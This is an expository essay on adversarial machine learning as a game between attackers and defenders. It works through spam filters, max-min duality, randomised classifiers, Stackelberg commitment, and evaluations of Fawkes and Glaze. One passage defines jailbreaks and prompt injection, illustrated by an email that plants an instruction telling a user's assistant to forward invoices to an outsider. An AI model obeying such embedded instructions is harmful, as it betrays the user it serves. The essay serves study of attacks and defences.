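# Who Moves First in Adversarial Machine Learning: Attacker-First and Defender-First Games, and Why Adaptive Attackers Remain Unsolved

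## Attackers, defenders and what counts as a move

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of such systems. Some attackers corrupt the data a model learns from, some extract private information from a finished model, and some give a finished model an input meant to make it go wrong. Researchers often treat this last case as a game between two players, in which much depends on who has to commit first.

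### A spam filter and its assumptions

To build an email spam filter, for example, engineers collect past emails and label each as spam or not spam. A learning algorithm then adjusts a long list of numbers, the model's parameters, until the formula they define gives the right label for nearly all of these training examples. The formula with its final numbers is the trained model. The engineers check it on a separate set of labelled emails, the test set, and the share it gets wrong is its error rate. Then they install it, usually with the parameters frozen. Ian Goodfellow's *A Research Agenda* (2019) explains that engineers freeze the parameters because they can examine a finished model thoroughly before release, but had no way to verify in advance that a model that kept learning would keep making good updates.

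The filter's error rate on the test set indicates how well it will do on future emails only if two assumptions hold. The first is that the training emails, the test emails and next month's emails all come from the same distribution, meaning the pattern of how often each kind of email turns up. The second is that each email is drawn independently, unaffected by the ones before it. Emails that meet both assumptions are called "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Ordinary mail comes close enough to meeting them for the filter to work.

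A spammer has no reason to respect either assumption, and unusual inputs break the first. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) mentions spammers who deliberately misspell the words that filters associate with spam, and others who put the whole message into an image drawn from scratch. A filter's error rate on ordinary mail is a poor predictor of how it will do on these messages. The problem predates the current interest in neural networks, and Vassilev and colleagues date the first demonstrations of attacks on spam filters to 2004.

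Breaking the second assumption takes even less skill. The spammer sends ordinary spam until one message gets through, then sends that message to everybody. This works because a frozen model normally gives the same answer to the same input. Goodfellow gives the example of an image classifier with an error rate of 2% and an attacker who may submit 10,000 pictures. The attacker needs about 50 attempts on average to find a mistake, then submits the same picture for the other 9,950, which raises the total error rate to 99.51%. To hold that total to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000. Goodfellow thinks this is impossible for many tasks, because some inputs are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier would err more often.

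### Adversarial examples, detectors and prompts

Researchers call an input built to mislead a model an adversarial example. The term originally referred to small alterations. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, altered photographs so slightly that people could see no difference, but image classifiers changed their answers. Much of the later literature kept the small alteration as part of the definition. Goodfellow, who says he coined the term, came to prefer a broader definition that first appeared in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a post he co-wrote. That definition covers any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake".

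In a lecture the following year, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) spelled out what this implies. The attacker need not start from a clean image or keep the change small. His own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, a deliberately odd setting, counts as an adversarial example, and a leading vision model tagged it only as "material". Mistakes are judged against the correct answer rather than a human observer's, because people fall for optical illusions too. An adversarial example also need not fool the model. If only successful attempts counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition for every model.

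Some definitions of an adversarial example are narrower. The NIST glossary requires a modified input that induces an error, and *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, also requires success. The broad definition is more useful for questions about the order of play. If an input must fool a particular model to count as an adversarial example, a set of attacks written before that model existed cannot yet contain any.

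Attackers also differ in what they may submit and what they want. A spammer can write anything that still delivers the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues contrast this with a pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter and may crop or distort the picture but has to keep the match watchable. Someone who steals a phone with a face lock can hold anything in front of the camera. The inputs an attacker may submit form the allowed set, and the threat model is the full statement of what the attacker may do, what they know and what resources they have. A spammer needs only a wrong answer that lets the message through (an untargeted attack), whereas an intruder at a face-recognition gate needs the system to return the name of someone who has access (a targeted attack).

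A defender can respond by improving the model or by adding a detector, a separate component that classifies inputs as ordinary or adversarial so that the system can refuse the adversarial ones.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack on language models by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something its designer has ruled out, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user. For example, a stranger might email someone whose assistant program can read and send email, and include an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The injection succeeds if the program carries out that instruction. This can work because the application combines the stranger's text with instructions from a more trusted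 party and passes it all to the model. NIST uses "prompt injection" more loosely, including a "direct" form in which the user is the attacker, so the two sources classify some attacks differently.

### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and look at the results. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box attacks by what the attacker gets back. If the filter returns a score, the attacker can compare two rejected drafts and keep the one that came closer to passing, but the attacker learns much less if it returns only a verdict. Vassilev and colleagues call intermediate cases "gray-box", such as when the attacker has the model's architecture but not its parameters. Usage varies a good deal,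 and Goodfellow asks anyone who writes "black box" to specify exactly how much access they mean.

A spammer with an account at the mail provider has verdict-only access, because they can send a draft to the account and see which folder it lands in. A spammer without an account can train a substitute filter and search for messages that get past it. Those messages may also get past the real filter, because inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. Goodfellow's lecture includes a result by Liu and colleagues, who made images to fool four image classifiers at once and then tested them on a fifth that they hadn't used to make the images. They repeated this with each of the five classifiers left out in turn, and the left-out classifier's accuracy on the images was never above 6%.

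### Who goes first?

Goodfellow gave the lecture as a keynote at IEEE's *1st Deep Learning and Security Workshop* on 24 May 2018. One slide, headed "Who goes first?", covers both cases. If the attacker goes first, the defender trains on the attacks, and "usually the defender wins". Goodfellow considers this case not much more interesting than dataset augmentation, the routine practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies of its own examples. If the defender goes first, the attacker can adapt. Goodfellow calls this case "extremely difficult" and the "main reason this topic is unsolved".

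Mail services face both cases, with the same people and technology. In the first, a spammer settles on a template and mails it out for a month. The engineers label a few thousand copies and retrain the filter, and the template stops working. In the second, the engineers release a new filter, and the spammer rewrites a message until it reaches the inbox.

The slide gives the verdicts without much argument. Gilmer and colleagues supply one in a passage published two months later, under the question "Who goes first and is the game repeated?". Goodfellow is one of the five authors, so the passage is better read as a fuller account of his view than as a second opinion. They argue that any procedure for making inputs defines a fixed distribution if it does not depend on the defender's model, even if that distribution looks nothing like ordinary mail. The defender can add samples from it to the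 training data, so that training and test inputs come from the same source again. This leaves an ordinary learning problem, of the kind machine learning handles well. If the procedure does depend on the model's parameters, retraining changes the inputs it produces, so the defender has no fixed distribution to sample.

Gilmer and colleagues apply this to detectors, which pick out adversarial images by their statistical peculiarities. Such a detector can work well so long as the attacker has to go first. Several research groups had proposed detectors, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then broke many of them with attacks that took the detectors into account. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules might have prevented this cycle, since the papers often did not specify which player had to commit first. Borrowing terms from earlier work by Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio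 Roli, they call a defence reactive if it adapts to attacks already in circulation and proactive if it has to anticipate attacks. Carlini and Wagner showed that several detectors failed as proactive defences, but did not discuss whether those detectors had any merit as reactive ones.

Many papers fix the order of moves without stating it. Goodfellow's notes to the lecture say that the white-box scenario "implies that the defender moves first", because nobody can inspect the parameters of a model that does not exist yet. A paper that reports white-box results therefore uses the harder game, whether or not it says so. The defender can also move first without giving the attacker white-box access. A mail provider does this when it deploys a filter, even if spammers can see only which folder their drafts end up in. Fenaux and Kerschbaum regard the order of the players as key to a practical understanding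 of the problem, and in their formal version of the game the defender trains the model before the attacker does anything.

A player moves by fixing a model, a filter, or a way of making inputs that the other side can respond to. Dates don't always show who moved first. Suppose a spammer wrote a template last year and sends it today to a filter that went live this morning. The template takes no account of the filter, so the spammer moved first, and the engineers could have trained on old copies. If the spammer instead uses a well-known search program that tries out wordings against whichever filter it faces, the program may be years older than the filter, but the messages it produces depend on the filter, so the spammer moves second. Gilmer and colleagues' condition, whether the procedure depends on the defender's model, classifies both cases correctly.

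Going second also helps some attackers more than others. Goodfellow's 2019 paper describes intruders trying to get past a face-recognition gate by wearing glasses with specially patterned frames. If they can test the glasses only at the gate, in front of a guard, each failure may lead to arrest, so they gain little from going second. If the same system is on sale, they can buy a copy and try out designs at home for as long as they like.

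The attacker is the party trying to make the model give a wrong or forbidden output, and the defender is the party that wants the model's outputs to be right. The word "attacker" implies no moral judgement. Goodfellow was an attacker when he photographed his apple, and so is a research team that breaks a defence to test it. Goodfellow's example of an attacker who goes first is the text CAPTCHA, the distorted lettering that websites use to keep programs out. The website is the attacker because it is trying to fool a neural network, and a spammer whose program reads the letters is the defender.

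Seven years after the lecture, Nasr and colleagues put the order of play into the title of their paper, and complained that researchers still test most defences for language models on fixed lists of old attacks. The 2018 verdicts leave open when the order of play decides the outcome, and why. Goodfellow wrote "usually" on the slide without specifying when the exceptions occur. Real spammers and mail providers also take turns, and Gilmer and colleagues expect this to change the defender's approach considerably.

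## The two games written as formulas

Let m be a model that the defender could build, and let a be an attack that the attacker could use. The loss L(m, a) is the share of attack inputs on which m gives the wrong answer under attack a. The defender wants a small loss and the attacker wants a large one. The game is zero-sum because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

In the defender-first game, the defender fixes a model and the attacker then picks whichever attack does most damage to it. The defender should therefore judge each model by its worst attack, and choose the model whose worst attack does least damage:

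Defender first: minₘ maxₐ L(m, a)

In the attacker-first game, the attacker fixes an attack and the defender picks the model that handles it best. The attacker should choose the attack that still does most damage after the defender's best reply:

Attacker first: maxₐ minₘ L(m, a)

Each formula lists the players from left to right in the order they move. Each a is a fixed set of inputs or a fixed way of making them. A search program that adapts to the filter is therefore a way of carrying out the maximisation once m is fixed, not one of the a's.

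The attacker-first loss can never exceed the defender-first loss, and the proof takes a few lines. Choose any model m and any attack a. The lowest loss that any model can achieve against a is at most L(m, a), because m is one of the models available. The highest loss that any attack can inflict on m is at least L(m, a), because a is one of the attacks available. So

lowest loss against a ≤ L(m, a) ≤ highest loss on m.

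The left-hand side depends only on a and the right-hand side only on m, and the inequality holds for every pair. It therefore holds for the attack that makes the left-hand side largest and the model that makes the right-hand side smallest, which gives

maxₐ minₘ L(m, a) ≤ minₘ maxₐ L(m, a).

In a zero-sum game, the defender never gains by moving first. This is the max-min inequality, or weak duality. The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the duality gap, which measures how much the defender loses by moving first instead of second.

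### Two filters and two kinds of spam

Suppose a mail provider can choose between two filters and a spammer between two attacks. Attack A misspells words on purpose, and attack B puts the message in a picture. The table gives the share of spam that gets through.

| | Attack A (misspelling) | Attack B (picture) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| Filter 2 | 60% | 10% | 60% |

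If the provider goes first and installs filter 1, the spammer sends pictures and 80% get through. If the provider installs filter 2, the spammer misspells words and 60% get through. The provider therefore chooses filter 2, and the loss is 60%. If the spammer goes first, the provider answers misspellings with filter 1 (5% get through) and pictures with filter 2 (10%), so the spammer chooses pictures and the loss is 10%. With the same filters and tricks, the loss is 50 percentage points higher when the provider goes first.

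The gap exists because neither filter works well against both attacks. If the provider also had a filter that missed 10% of each, the miss rate would be 10% whichever side moved first, and the provider could install that filter and announce that it was using it.

Without such a filter, the provider can still choose between filters 1 and 2 at random and keep the result secret. Suppose the provider uses filter 1 with probability 0.4, and the spammer knows the odds but not the outcome. Misspelled messages then get through at a rate of 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 60% = 38%, and pictures at 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%. With any other odds, one of the two attacks would get through more than 38% of the time.

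The spammer can randomise too. If they misspell with probability 0.56 and send a picture otherwise, filter 1 lets through 0.56 × 5% + 0.44 × 80% = 38%, and filter 2 also lets through 38%. Either side can now announce its odds first without losing anything, so the gap between the two orders disappears. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two orders give the same result in every zero-sum game with a finite number of options, provided both players may randomise.

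For larger tables, a computer can find the odds by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) applies this to a table made from leading published attacks and defences. If an attacker invents a new attack, however, the table gains a column, and the old odds carry no guarantee against that attack.

### Order and knowledge

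The provider's 38% loss depends on keeping the draw secret. If the spammer finds out which filter the provider drew, they send pictures against filter 1 and misspellings against filter 2, and the loss is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%. That is worse than the defender-first loss of 60% from always using filter 2, so a provider who expects the draw to leak should go back to filter 2.

Whether randomising helps thus depends on what the second player sees. In the standard turn-based model, which *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) uses, the second player sees the probability of each action the first player might take. In practice, according to *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), the second player more commonly sees only the action the first player took.

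Moving later helps only if the player can respond to the earlier move, and partial knowledge of that move gives part of the advantage. Suppose the provider draws a filter once, with the odds above, and keeps it for a month, while the spammer sends one misspelled test message to their own account. If it arrives, the provider is almost certainly using filter 2, so the spammer keeps misspelling. If it doesn't, filter 1 is more likely, so the spammer switches to pictures. The spammer's next message, newly written, gets through 54.5% of the time. This one test gives the spammer more than half the advantage of seeing the filter itself.

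Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank one kind of attacker knowledge above another if the second can be computed efficiently from the first. A filter's score ranks above its verdict, for example, because anyone can work out the verdict from the score but not the other way round. They also find that attackers who cannot query the target model but know about its training data or training process can mount attacks almost as potent as those of attackers who can query it. An attacker who can predict the defender's move well enough has nearly the same advantage as one who has seen it.

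### Can a classifier hide behind randomness?

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing only their own. It is pure if neither player randomises and mixed if at least one does. The two-filter game has a mixed equilibrium at the odds above but no pure one, because for every pairing of filter and attack, one side would gain by switching.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) showed a similar result for binary classifiers in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. Their attacker can move each input a short distance but incurs a small penalty, either for every input altered or for the distance moved. Under the per-input penalty, the attacker moves only inputs close enough to the classifier's decision boundary to push across it. This leaves a strip beside the boundary that holds only inputs from the other class, which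 the classifier already misclassified. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip, but this moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues prove that this game has no pure equilibrium under either penalty and that the duality gap is always greater than zero. In their setting, an attack designed to work on any classifier is always weaker than one designed for a specific classifier.

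They also prove that for every deterministic classifier there is a randomised one with a lower worst-case loss. To build it, they find the best attack on the first classifier, train a second classifier on the attacked inputs, and choose between the two at random for each input. An attack that works on one tends to fail on the other. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Their mixture correctly classified 55% of attacked images, compared with 42% for a single classifier with adversarial training (training on attacks recomputed at every step). Its accuracy on clean images was slightly lower, at 80% compared with 83%.

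That proof assumes an attacker who doesn't randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets both sides randomise, and illustrates why with points on a line. Half of the points are labelled "minus" and lie at 0. The other half are labelled "plus" and are split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. A left-hand classifier answers "plus" only for points well to the left of 0, and a right-hand classifier only for points well to the right. Each alone gets every point wrong under attack. If the defender tosses a coin between them, the attacker has to guess which way to push the points at 0, and the loss falls from 1 to 3/4. But if the attacker always pushes those points to the right, a defender who knows this can use the left-hand classifier and cut the loss to 1/2. So the attacker also has to toss a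 coin when going first. When both sides toss coins, neither gains by changing, and the loss is 3/4 whoever goes first.

Meunier and colleagues then prove a general result. Under mild conditions on the loss, which cover ordinary neural networks, the duality gap is zero whenever the defender may randomise over models and the attacker over alterations. This means the lowest loss that a randomised defender can guarantee by going first equals the highest loss that an attacker can guarantee without seeing the defender's choice. When the defender goes first in this theorem, the attacker knows the probability of each model but not which one is drawn.

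The practical gains have been much smaller than this might suggest. Finding the attacker's exact best reply is usually NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case, so Meunier and colleagues had to approximate it. Their mixtures of neural networks beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by a little over one percentage point, but training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

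Even measured gains may be illusory. The loss from any particular attack is only a lower bound on maxₐ L(m, a), so a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), PGD can fail to find a successful alteration against a randomised group of linear classifiers even when one exists. Under an attack tailored to such groups, randomised groups of neural networks were more vulnerable on CIFAR-10 than single networks with ordinary adversarial training. The 55% may therefore overstate the mixture's real strength, since it was measured with a version of PGD, although Pinot and colleagues had adapted that version to the mixture.

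Randomness also has a drawback when the spammer can try again. The theorem leaves this out because it covers only the average loss on a single attempt. Suppose the provider draws a new filter for every message, with the same odds as before, and the spammer keeps resending the same picture. Eventually the provider draws filter 1, which passes 80% of pictures, so at least 80% of pictures get through. If the provider always used filter 2, resending would not help, and only the original 60% would get through.

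If a randomised classifier is right with probability p on each try, it is right on all of N independent tries with probability pᴺ, which at p = 0.95 is about 8% after 50 tries. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They tested it on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. As the number of tries grew, the defence's accuracy fell below that of a version that used the same noise patterns every time, even with 100 copies, the number its designers had used.

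They then tested whether randomness helps by fixing the noise in three published defences and attacking the random and fixed versions with full knowledge of the model. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote included about five copies. For a second defence, which nudges images towards more typical ones, they were nearly identical. The third, DiffPure, uses an image-generating model to clean the input. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. Lucas and colleagues conclude that defenders should avoid randomness where they can when the attacker has the whole model. Their results support this well for the first two defences, but for DiffPure they don't settle whether the noise gave real protection or only made successful attacks harder to find.

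### An idealised game in which order stops mattering

The gap can also close without randomness, if the defender has enough models to choose from. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) considers two-class classification where every mistake counts the same. The attacker may move each input by up to a distance ε, and the defender may divide the input space in any way, except for some sets too irregular to measure. Pydi and Jog prove that a pure equilibrium exists and that both orders of play give the same loss, so "there is no advantage to a player making the first move".

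The reason is easiest to see when the two classes are equally common. Pair each input from one class with an input from the other. If the two inputs in a pair lie within 2ε of each other, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, and the classifier will get one of them wrong whatever it answers. The attacker's best plan is to pair as many inputs as possible this way. If a share s of the inputs can be paired, the loss is s/2. This plan doesn't depend on the classifier, so the attacker loses nothing by announcing it. Pydi and Jog show that the defender can limit the loss to s/2, or as close to it as desired, whatever the attacker does.

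In the example with points on a line, the attacker can move points by 1 and every "plus" lies within 2 of every "minus", so all of them can be paired and the loss should be 1/2. The attacker can guarantee at least this loss by moving all the "plus" points to 0, and the defender can guarantee at most this loss by always answering "minus". This is lower than the 3/4 that the coin toss gave, and it needs no randomness. The defender needed a coin earlier only because it had just two classifiers to choose from.

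Several of the theorem's assumptions fail in practice. The theorem lets the defender choose any classifier, but real defenders choose from neural networks of some fixed structure, and Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) state in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* that Nash equilibria do not exist in that case. The theorem's defender also knows the true distribution of the data, whereas real defenders have only a sample, and in practice neither side can compute its best reply exactly. Pydi and Jog leave open whether their equilibrium result extends to the many tasks with more than two classes, or to attackers who can do more than move an input a limited distance, such as a spammer who can rewrite the whole message.

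The theorem also assumes that the attacker faces no penalty for altering an input, which explains the apparent conflict with Pinot and colleagues. They consider the equilibrium in the penalty-free game trivial because it requires the attacker to move every input, including those where the attack cannot work. With even a small penalty, the pure equilibrium disappears.

I find the limits on the defender more important than the missing cost.

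If the two classes lie more than 2ε apart, no pair is close enough to merge, so by the theorem the loss is zero whichever player moves first. This is probably the usual case for photographs of different objects and alterations too small to see. A perfect defence then exists, and the defender could safely move first with it, but the theorem gives no method for training a network to match it.

### When going first helps

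So far, every loss to the defender has been an equal gain to the attacker, but this isn't true of real email. A provider also cares about genuine messages that the filter blocks by mistake, which don't matter to the spammer, and the spammer has their own costs. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) describes the two sides' costs as "not necessarily antagonistic". In such games, the max-min inequality no longer determines who benefits from the order of play, and going first can be an advantage.

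Suppose the provider can run a lenient or a strict filter, and the spammer can send a light or a heavy campaign. The strict filter stops more spam but also blocks genuine mail, which costs the provider 4. A heavy campaign costs the spammer 5 more than a light one. The provider's loss is the spam delivered plus the cost of blocked genuine mail, and the spammer's gain is the spam delivered minus the cost of the campaign.

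| | Light campaign | Heavy campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | Spam delivered 2; provider loses 2, spammer gains 2 | Spam delivered 8; provider loses 8, spammer gains 3 |
| Strict filter | Spam delivered 1; provider loses 5, spammer gains 1 | Spam delivered 5; provider loses 9, spammer gains 0 |

Whatever the spammer does, the provider loses less with the lenient filter (2 instead of 5 against a light campaign, 8 instead of 9 against a heavy one). If the provider goes second, or both choose at once, the spammer expects the lenient filter and sends a heavy campaign, so the provider loses 8. If the provider goes first and commits to the strict filter, the spammer does better with a light campaign, and the provider loses only 5.

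The provider's commitment has to be binding, because once the light campaign is under way, the provider will want to switch back to the lenient filter. A spammer who expects this will send the heavy campaign after all. How fast each side can update therefore affects which side can lead.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with a leader who commits and a follower who responds. In the original version, summarised in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a company gains an advantage over its rival by committing first to how much it will produce. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied the idea to spam, treating the filter's owner as the leader and the sender as the follower. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, write the general problem in two steps. The first step finds the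 attacker's best attack against each possible defence. The second chooses the defence that is best for the defender, given those replies. If the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, this reduces to minₘ maxₐ L(m, a).

Both steps require the leader to know the follower's goals and costs. In a review of the field, Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues call this assumption doubtful in security, where adversaries try to conceal information. Suppose the provider commits to the strict filter because it believes a heavy campaign costs the spammer 5 more than a light one, when the real difference is only 3. The spammer then does better with the heavy campaign even against the strict filter (5 − 3 = 2, against 1 for the light one), and the provider loses 9, more than the 8 it would have lost by staying lenient.

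## Attacker first: why training on the attack usually works

The argument that Gilmer and colleagues supply for Goodfellow's attacker-first verdict has four premises, and they leave the last one unstated:

1. An attack procedure that takes no account of the defender's model draws its inputs from a fixed distribution.
2. The defender can collect samples from that distribution and label them correctly.
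3. A model that does well on enough samples from a distribution will do about as well on new samples from it.
4. At least one model within the defender's reach does well on those samples.

Suppose a spammer has a program that randomly swaps letters in an advertisement without consulting the filter. The email provider can collect 10,000 of the program's messages from users' spam reports, which also label them, and train a new filter on them. If all four premises hold, most of the spammer's next messages go to the spam folder. Gilmer and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim, that the new model will do better against this particular procedure. How much better it does depends on whether a good enough filter exists.

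### From a sample to the next message

The step from samples to new messages has a mathematical basis. Call the share of sampled messages that a filter gets wrong its measured error, and the share it would get wrong over the whole distribution its true error. For a single filter, chosen before anyone looks at a sample of n independent messages, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than ε:

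P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The provider, however, chooses a filter after seeing the sample, and the one with the lowest measured error may just have been lucky. To allow for this, add up the chances for all k candidate filters. The chance that any of them is off by more than ε is then at most 2k·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √((ln k + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

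With a million candidates, 10,000 messages and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), ε is √((13.8 + 5.3) / 20,000), or about 0.031. Measured and true error then differ by at most about 3 percentage points for all million filters, so a filter that misses 2% of the sample will miss at most about 5% of what the program writes next. The number of candidates matters little because ε depends on the logarithm of that number. The margin is 1.6 points with one candidate and 4.1 points with a trillion.

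A large neural network has so many possible settings that this formula gives no useful guarantee. For ten million parameters of 32 bits each, ε is far above 100%. Engineers avoid this problem by fixing the network before they measure its error on a separate test set, so the margin for a single candidate applies.

Both errors refer to the distribution the sample came from, so the formula gives no guarantee against a new attack. Filter 1 in the earlier example missed 5% of misspelled messages and 80% of pictures. If the spammer starts sending a fifth of the spam as pictures, the miss rate rises to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%, no matter how many misspelled messages the provider collected. The formula also doesn't cover a spammer who resends one successful message, because those messages aren't independent. That spammer is no longer moving first, because the choice of message depends on the filter.

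### Three meanings of "the attack"

When engineers report that a filter resists "the attack", they may mean a list of inputs, such as the 5,000 messages the spammer sent last month. They may mean a procedure that generates inputs, such as the letter-swapping program. Or they may mean the allowed set, which for a spammer contains every message that still delivers the advertisement.

A filter can block every message on the list and still miss new ones from the program. In the extreme case, it stores the 5,000 messages word for word and blocks only those. Training on a large sample of the program's output and testing on messages held back from training guard against this.

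A filter that resists the program may still fail on the allowed set, because the guarantee covers only the average message the program writes. If an advertisement has 20 words and each has ten readable spellings, there are 10²⁰ versions, and a filter that misses one in a billion still misses 10¹¹ of them. A program that picks spellings at random will almost never produce one of these, but a spammer who searches against the filter needs to find only one. Conversely, a filter that catches everything in the allowed set also catches anything a program or list can produce from it.

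### Photographs that must fool every later model

A spammer whose template stops working can write another, but someone who posts an altered photograph can't change the copies others have already downloaded.

Some companies collect named photographs from the web to build face-recognition systems. Fawkes, a free program from the University of Chicago, alters a photograph before its owner posts it, in ways that should be almost invisible to people. A system trained on such photographs should learn to associate the owner with features their real face lacks, and so fail to recognise them in an ordinary picture from a security camera. The photograph's owner is the attacker here, and the company is the defender.

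In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run they altered all the "online" pictures of one celebrity, left that person's test pictures unchanged, and measured how often the system misidentified the test pictures. They averaged the results over 20 celebrities. A standard system that was not adapted to the tools misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

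Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then let the company respond. Both tools are public, so a company can run them on unaltered photographs it already has. The researchers did this with half of the celebrities and trained the model to give both versions of a picture the same name. The error rate for people who used the tools fell to that of the average person. They also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It found 99.8% of the altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered. They point out that training against these tools is much easier than adversarial training, because the attack is fixed.

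A company can also wait for newer models. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only the model it was designed against. Version 1.0, from April 2021, fooled its target model every time and also fooled several others, but it failed against MagFace, which had been published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose image model, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces. Neither MagFace nor the adapted CLIP had been trained to resist either tool.

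CLIP can be fooled too, so a new tool could target it, but that would not help people whose pictures the company already has. When half of a person's pictures carried the old Fawkes alteration and half the new one, the model that version 1.0 had fooled every time had an error rate of only 6%. A company can also use only pictures from before the first such tool appeared. In the notation of the two games, the photograph's owner picks a once, and the company then minimises over every model anyone builds while the face stays recognisable. People who instead wear patterned glasses to fool the camera itself move second.

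The experiments used neatly cropped pictures, and only one person at a time used a tool, which may have made the company's task easier than it would be in practice. Even so, Fawkes's designers later came to much the same view of its long-term prospects. Around its launch, one of them, Ben Zhao, told the University of Chicago's computer science department that countermeasures might appear in the short term but such tools would keep a significant role in the long run. *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology*, a later survey by Wenger, Shan, Zhao and colleagues (2023), concludes that no existing tool protects people against systems that keep improving. A company that holds a protected photograph can try to break the protection as often as it likes and needs only one success.

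### Artworks and the people who copy them

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to art. Anyone can train an image-generating model a little further on an artist's pictures and use it to produce new pictures in that artist's style. Glaze adds barely visible changes, called "style cloaks", to the artist's pictures so that a model trained on them learns a different style. The model might treat a realistic charcoal portrait as an abstract painting, for example. The artist is the attacker, and the person copying the style is the defender.

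In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two other tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five contemporary artists. They trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on 18 pictures by each artist, once with protection and once without, and gave both versions the same ten prompts. Five people then compared each pair of images for quality and style. These raters should prefer the image from the model trained on protected art about half the time if the tool had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

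Human raters preferred imitations trained on Glaze-protected art to imitations trained on unprotected art 30% of the time, even though Hönig and colleagues had not tried to bypass the tool. Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attributed the gap to small differences in the training script, which an artist can't control. They then tried "noisy upscaling", which adds random noise to a protected picture and uses an off-the-shelf program to restore the detail. This raised the median across artists to 40% or more for all three tools they tested (Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth). The techniques it combines already existed when the tools came out.

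Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, had little effect for artists whom the image generator didn't already know. Noisy upscaling did about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). However, the judges were paid online workers, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part. The sample of ten artists was also small, and the strength of the protection varied widely between them.

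The Glaze team confirmed some of these results and released version 2.1 with added protection against noisy upscaling. They objected that the method damages the style as it removes the protection, especially in textured work, because it replaces many of the artist's pixels with the program's guesses. They also rejected what they took to be the paper's message, that an imperfect tool is worse than none, and compared Glaze with spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful without any guarantee about the future.

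The comparison only partly holds. An updated spam filter covers future mail, which is what the provider needs, but an updated Glaze can't protect a picture that somebody has already saved. The team accepts on the Glaze website that the tool is "not a permanent solution" and credits Radiya-Dixit and colleagues with the point. The team has a stronger argument that artists are losing income now, so a tool that stops some copyists for a year or two is worth having even if someone breaks it later. It is less clear how many it stops, since copyists reached the 30% figure with an ordinary script and no countermeasures.

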